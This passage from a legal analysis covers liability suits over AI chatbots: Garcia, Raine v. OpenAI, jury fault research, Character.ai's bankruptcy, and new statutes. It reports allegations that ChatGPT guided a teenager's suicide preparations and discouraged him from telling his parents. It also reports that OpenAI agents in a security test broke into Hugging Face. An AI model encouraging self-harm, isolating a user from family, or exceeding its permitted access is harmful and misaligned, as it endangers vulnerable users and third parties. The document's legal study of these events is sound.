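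At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence for her allegation. In Florida, a warning claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warning that came with the product or already knew the risk. The company could have argued that a notice inside the app would have reached only her son, who had downloaded the app himself. Garcia could have answered that his parents acted when they saw a problem, by taking him to a therapist and confiscating his phone. A warning addressed to parents might also have led the therapist to look at his use of the app.

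### Causation after a suicide

A plaintiff has to prove that the death would probably not have happened without the defect, and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks this connection. They make exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person, and for those whose carelessness caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have a good argument that if an app is defective because it may encourage vulnerable users to kill themselves, a user's suicide is foreseeable, since it is the very risk that made the app defective. They must still prove that the particular user would probably have lived without the defect.

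Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had guided his preparations and offered to help with a suicide note. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they plead design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so they could still recover for negligence if their strict liability claims fail.

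OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that Raine's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company said that:

- ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.
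- He had also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they ignored him.

Radio Royal quotes a passage in which OpenAI also attributed the harm, to the extent that it had any "cause", to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* gives a fuller reply from the family's side, which alleges that OpenAI twice changed its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. The reply also says that the chatbot discouraged Raine from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI has no explanation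 for the chatbot's messages in his last hours. If the allegation about the Model Spec is true, the family could support its design claim by pointing to a decision that people at OpenAI made, without having to explain the model's inner workings.

The figure of 100 referrals helps both sides. OpenAI can argue that another referral would have made no difference, which weakens any claim based on a missing warning or hand-off. The family can argue that the system recognised the danger more than 100 times and carried on the conversation. Fortune (2025) reports, in its account of the suit, that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the chatbot often offered no crisis resources. These numbers are compatible with OpenAI's. Stopping the conversation and bringing in a person is a different design from suggesting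 a crisis line and continuing to talk, and it would probably have been fairly cheap to add, since OpenAI could already detect such messages.

Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves, because a defendant is generally responsible for making a vulnerable person's condition worse. But they do make it harder to show that he would otherwise have survived. The misuse defence looks weaker than this causation argument, because manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will confide in a chatbot that answers sympathetically.

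Much depends on the transcripts. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December update says the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

### How jurors may divide the blame

A plaintiff who proves causation may still recover less than the full loss, because juries can assign part of the fault to the injured person. California reduces the award by that share. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred recovery when the injured person was more than half to blame.

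Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide fault when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

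Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one. When they could no longer blame it, the company often did not receive all of the AI's share. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. Part of this was rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage even if their relative blame stays the same. A shift towards the victim or user remained in 26 of 95 responses (27%) after allowing for that. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%.

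In a third round, the researchers explained how fault percentages affect payment. Some participants learned of rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives the victim nothing at 50% fault. They rarely moved across such a threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only of rules without a threshold. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect on its own, although together they raised the share of outcomes favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points.

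Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let a victim collect the whole award from any one of them. This would do little for a family like the Raines, because in a chatbot suicide the user and the victim are the same person, so any blame shifted to the user reduces the family's award. In the experiment's four invented cases, the user and the victim were different people. The experiment also concerned negligence, and none of its cases involved a suicide or a defective design. Participants answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate.

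### Whether design-defect law suits AI

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is a leading supporter of using product liability for AI. Eight months before Conway's ruling, she wrote in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), an essay for the legal-policy site Lawfare, that few approaches to preventing or mitigating AI harms "hold as much promise" as product liability. In a longer article about AI in medical devices, Sharkey (2024) argues that lawsuits produce information about risks and deter unsafe design, especially while regulators develop ways to monitor products already in use. According to the review in Jotwell, she prefers such monitoring to approval before release. She therefore wants liability to work alongside regulation.

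The Raine case gives her argument some support. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls limiting how teenagers use ChatGPT and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress. The suit created both publicity and a risk of paying damages, and the company may have been responding to the publicity as much as to the risk.

Dickinson also trusts judge-made law, but he is less confident that the present tests can handle opaque systems. One option, he writes, is to change nothing and accept that people who cannot prove wrongdoing will go without compensation. Another is to apply truly strict liability to AI, as courts already do to manufacturing defects. Plaintiffs would then not have to find a better-trained model, but they would still have to prove causation, which is the harder problem after a suicide. Without some test of defect, a company might also have to pay whenever its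 chatbot contributed to a death, however carefully it had designed the product.

The argument for ordinary negligence is that it focuses on what the company knew and did. The Raines' allegation about the Model Spec fits it well. In practice, negligence may differ little from a strict-liability design claim, except in California, where strict liability can shift the burden of proof to the company.

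Regulation can apply before anyone dies, and it doesn't require a family to prove what caused a particular death. An economic model by Chen and colleagues suggests that liability can work well for ordinary losses, especially if companies pay more than the cost of the harm they cause, but that regulation can do better against extreme risks too large for any company to pay for. Suicides linked to chatbots are ordinary losses in that sense, because a large AI company can afford the damages. But the model assumes that courts can connect the harm to the product, and it covers harm to third parties, not users.

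Dickinson objects that rules written for one technology soon go out of date. His example is a 1901 Minnesota law requiring licensed elevator operators in cities with more than 50,000 people. But he also mentions statutes requiring safety clutches on elevators, and a rule requiring a crisis hand-off would be closer to those.

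## Who can be made to pay, and what has followed

If Garcia had won a verdict against Character Technologies, she could have collected only what the company was able to pay. She had also sued Google, which she said had helped make the app, and the company's two founders personally. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida kept Google in the case, and kept the founders in it until there was evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them.

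### Google as a supplier

Google said that it neither made nor distributed Character A.I. and had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it services. But under Florida law, a component part manufacturer is also liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. Even if the part was sound, the manufacturer can be liable if it "substantially participates" in building the part into the product's design, and doing so makes the product defective and causes the harm.

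Conway thought Garcia had alleged a "considerable level of involvement" by Google, enough to support the claim against it. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". As evidence that Google took part in the integration, she pointed to its cloud services and alleged that without its specialised chips, Character A.I. "wouldn't be a product". The claim would have failed if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, because Google would then have supplied no part. Conway cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make the brand-name company their supplier.

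The inference from supplying chips to taking part in the design is weak. The defect Conway identified in this part of the order was the language model's human-like manner, and a firm that rents out computing power may have no say in that. Conway herself cited a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the cars. The dates also weaken Garcia's argument. The cloud partnership began in May 2023, about a month after her son started using the app, so it could have kept the app running for most of his ten months on it but could not have shaped the version he first downloaded. Her allegation about where the model came from is more promising. She made it "on information and belief", meaning without first-hand knowledge, but Google's internal records could have confirmed or refuted it.

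Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This requires showing that someone else committed a wrong, and that the defendant actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. Carelessness about warning signs is not enough. Google argued that the theory could not apply to strict liability, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing of the defect. Judge Conway answered that a plaintiff could still prove that a helper knew of it.

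To show what Google knew, Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA. She compared them to a bank's investigation of a customer who was running a Ponzi scheme, which an appeals court had accepted as a sign that the bank knew of the fraud. The comparison is imperfect, because the bank had investigated the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's staff had studied an earlier model that Google controlled. Google's knowledge that LaMDA could mislead people is some evidence that it knew Character A.I. would, but a jury could reasonably have wanted more.

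On the question of assistance, Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a suit over the Islamic State's use of social media. Twitter had offered the group the same service as everyone else, whereas Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

These cases give suppliers of AI models and computing a rough guide to their exposure.

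| What the supplier did | Case Conway discussed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published something that another firm copied | *Levine v. Wyeth* | Not a component supplier |
| Designed a part together with the product's maker | *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* | Not substantial participation in integrating it |
| Offered everyone the same service | *Twitter v. Taamneh* | Not substantial assistance |
| Contributed its own technology and tailored computing | *Garcia* | Enough to survive a motion to dismiss |

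A cloud company that sells standard capacity faces little risk from this. A company that licenses a language model to app makers is more exposed, even if it offers every customer the same terms, because a supplier of a defective part is liable even if it did not help integrate that part into the product. Conway did not decide whether the model Google allegedly supplied was itself defective.

Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character Technologies matters less to liability than its size suggests, because it came five months after Sewell Setzer died and so cannot have contributed to his death.

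### The founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas live outside Florida, and Garcia conceded that the court had no direct power over them under either Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants or constitutional due process. She relied instead on the "alter ego" exception, which lets a court with power over a company also reach owners who have misused it. A plaintiff must show that the owners controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

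Garcia alleged that the founders had personally written much of the model's code, and had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules before returning to Google and leaving behind "a shell of a company". Conway wrote that such allegations "conceivably could support" the alter-ego theory. The founders had filed sworn statements disputing jurisdiction, but the statements did not address that theory. The founders said they had not noticed it in the complaint, which never used the phrase "alter ego". Conway denied their motion for the time being and let them renew it after 90 days, so that Garcia could gather evidence.

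Garcia would have needed a good deal of evidence to hold the founders personally liable for the company's conduct. Florida courts do not impose that liability merely because one or two people own and control a company, since limiting personal liability is a legitimate reason to form one. Leaving Google to release a chatbot that Google considered unsafe might count as an improper purpose, but many start-ups begin when an employer turns down an idea. The "shell" allegation also concerns the 2024 deal, which could have made damages harder to collect but could not have injured Garcia's son.

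### The settlement

No court decided whether Google or the founders were liable. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed "in principle" to settle with several families, and the court filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). It is not publicly known whether Google paid anything, or how much. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that these were individual suits, so the settlements created no fund for other users.

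The case settled before Garcia could prove the component theory or an appeals court could reject it. By then, other plaintiffs had already sued the same defendants. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* lists suits for families in Colorado and New York against Character Technologies, both founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

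### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A CNN report, republished by Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), emphasises the claims that the app had harmed teenagers. But the company also told the court that developing its technology had cost too much, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Litigation was one of several causes, and the public accounts do not show how much it contributed.

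The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Disney opened the bidding at $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, says Disney had earlier demanded that the company remove Disney characters from the app.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character Technologies chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid for the app and its users' data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character Technologies name the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", Character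 Technologies said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence, along with certain legal claims that Character Technologies owns, for the original $20 million. Neither sale is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

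A bankruptcy filing automatically halts injured users' suits against the company. They must instead file claims in the bankruptcy, and they generally share with other unsecured creditors whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million. The company owes more than $50 million, possibly far more, so a family with a strong case may collect only part of what it is owed. The halt does not normally protect other defendants, so Garcia's theories about Google and the founders matter more to plaintiffs now than when Conway ruled on them.

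#### Whether the buyer takes on the claims

A company that buys another's business may ordinarily inherit some liability for its products, but a bankruptcy court can cut off that liability. Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its notice to creditors, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Both statute and case law allow such sales, according to *New or Used (or Unknown)* (Keach and Douglass, 2021), a paper on the limits of the orders approving them. Courts that accept the practice often also forbid injured people to sue the buyer, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023). In extreme cases, they direct the claims to a fund, often drawn from the sale proceeds.

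The limits concern people injured after the sale. In *Grumman Olson*, a federal court in New York considered whether a free-and-clear order stopped such a person from suing the buyer. McCullough and Duncan (2012), in *Important Court Decision Addresses Scope of Successor Liability Releases*, conclude from the ruling that buyers may still be liable for what the seller did before bankruptcy if nobody was hurt until afterwards.

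A chatbot makes this problem harder than a truck does, because its harm can build up over months of conversation.

| When the user chatted | When the harm occurred | Whom the user or family could pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Before the sale | The bankrupt company, and any supplier or founder found liable |
| Before the sale | After the sale | The same defendants, and perhaps the buyer, under *Grumman Olson* |
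| After the sale | After the sale | The buyer, for the app it now runs |

Smirks and Pangs has tried to avoid the liability described in the middle row. The agreement it signed on 16 November requires a court order finding that it has no liability for "any user interactions" before closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). If the judge grants the order, a user who became attached to a Character in 2025 and harmed himself in 2027 would face a dispute over which conversations had caused the harm. A court might also refuse to enforce the order against someone who had not yet been injured when the judge signed it, and so had no reason to object.

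Character Technologies says that it will not transfer the accounts of users under eighteen, which should keep most children out of that dispute. But state attorneys general told the court that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults, because it did not verify ages adequately between 2022 and 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They want any buyer to check ages without relying on self-declared birthdays, adopt crisis safeguards, and end misleading claims about whether Characters are human. Forty-two attorneys general later moved to block the sale, Harrison Dupré reports.

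Several of these demands match the design defects that Garcia alleged. If the judge made them conditions of the sale, the app would change without a jury finding it defective. But Smirks and Pangs' agreement calls for an order that imposes only duties it has accepted. The company's existing limits on teenagers' chats are also voluntary, so a new owner could drop them.

### The suits against OpenAI

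The litigation has meanwhile moved towards OpenAI, a defendant with far more money. In February 2026 California's courts coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT before one judge in San Francisco, as JCCP 5431. The suits remain separate, and each plaintiff must still prove what caused his or her own injury, but the judge handles the questions they share, including whether ChatGPT is a product. A ruling on that question would affect more families than Conway's did.

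Judge Richard Seeborg declined to halt a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, so state and federal judges may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but only as one Florida federal judge's view of the law.

Both cases involve people who were hurt by someone else's use of a chatbot. That does not bar them from suing in strict liability, which Florida's Supreme Court extended to foreseeable bystanders in the 1970s. Causation is the greater obstacle. A defendant can argue that a killer's deliberate crime broke the causal link between the chatbot and the deaths, and can cite *James v. Meow Media*, the failed suit over violent games and films. The plaintiffs' best answer is that a chatbot, unlike a film, responds to what a particular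 user says he is planning.

Section 230 is a less natural defence for OpenAI than for a social media company, because ChatGPT generates its own replies. OpenAI would have to argue that a reply built from training data and a user's prompt is someone else's content.

### Winning without the product label

Social media litigation suggests that plaintiffs may not need to persuade a court that chatbots are products. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, ruled that social media platforms were not products under strict liability law but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for negligent design.

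Kuhl's ruling and the verdict are consistent because a negligence claim does not require a product. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot may need only a negligence claim if internal documents show, for example, that managers knew of a danger and loosened a safeguard anyway.

The product label would still make a difference in some cases. Without it, a plaintiff in California loses the chance to shift the burden of proof to the company. The component rule also gives plaintiffs an established basis for suing suppliers. One jury's verdict about platforms that arrange other people's posts does not show how jurors would treat a chatbot that writes its own messages.

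### Statutes and bills

Legislators can decide whether software is a product without waiting for judges, as the European Union did in Directive 2024/2853. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It covers makers of defective components, and it counts medically recognised harm to psychological health as an injury. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This presumption would help with opaque models, which make defects hard for American plaintiffs to prove.

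Even so, the directive may not end the argument over design and content. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A European company could argue that a chatbot's words are such information, much as Character Technologies did in Florida.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause, so plaintiffs would no longer depend on each state's definition of a product. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

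California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make AI a product, and it leaves other defences available, including that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT did not cause a user's suicide, but it could not avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT acted autonomously.

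### Harm done by AI agents

AB 316 may matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Plaintiffs in negligence cases usually argue that a risk was foreseeable and precautions were missing, and California's allegation does not depend on calling the agents products.

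Strict product liability would fit the incident badly, since Section 402A covers physical harm from products that have been sold. OpenAI was testing these agents, not selling them, and the damage from a computer break-in is often financial. If AB 316 applies to a suit by the state, it would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted on their own, but California would still have to prove that OpenAI should have expected the break-in and failed to prevent it.

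The European directive applies product liability to software, and would treat an agent that a company has put on the market the same way. A consumer whose agent destroyed personal files could recover for the lost data without proving negligence. A business could not recover money it lost because an agent placed a bad order, since the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial loss.
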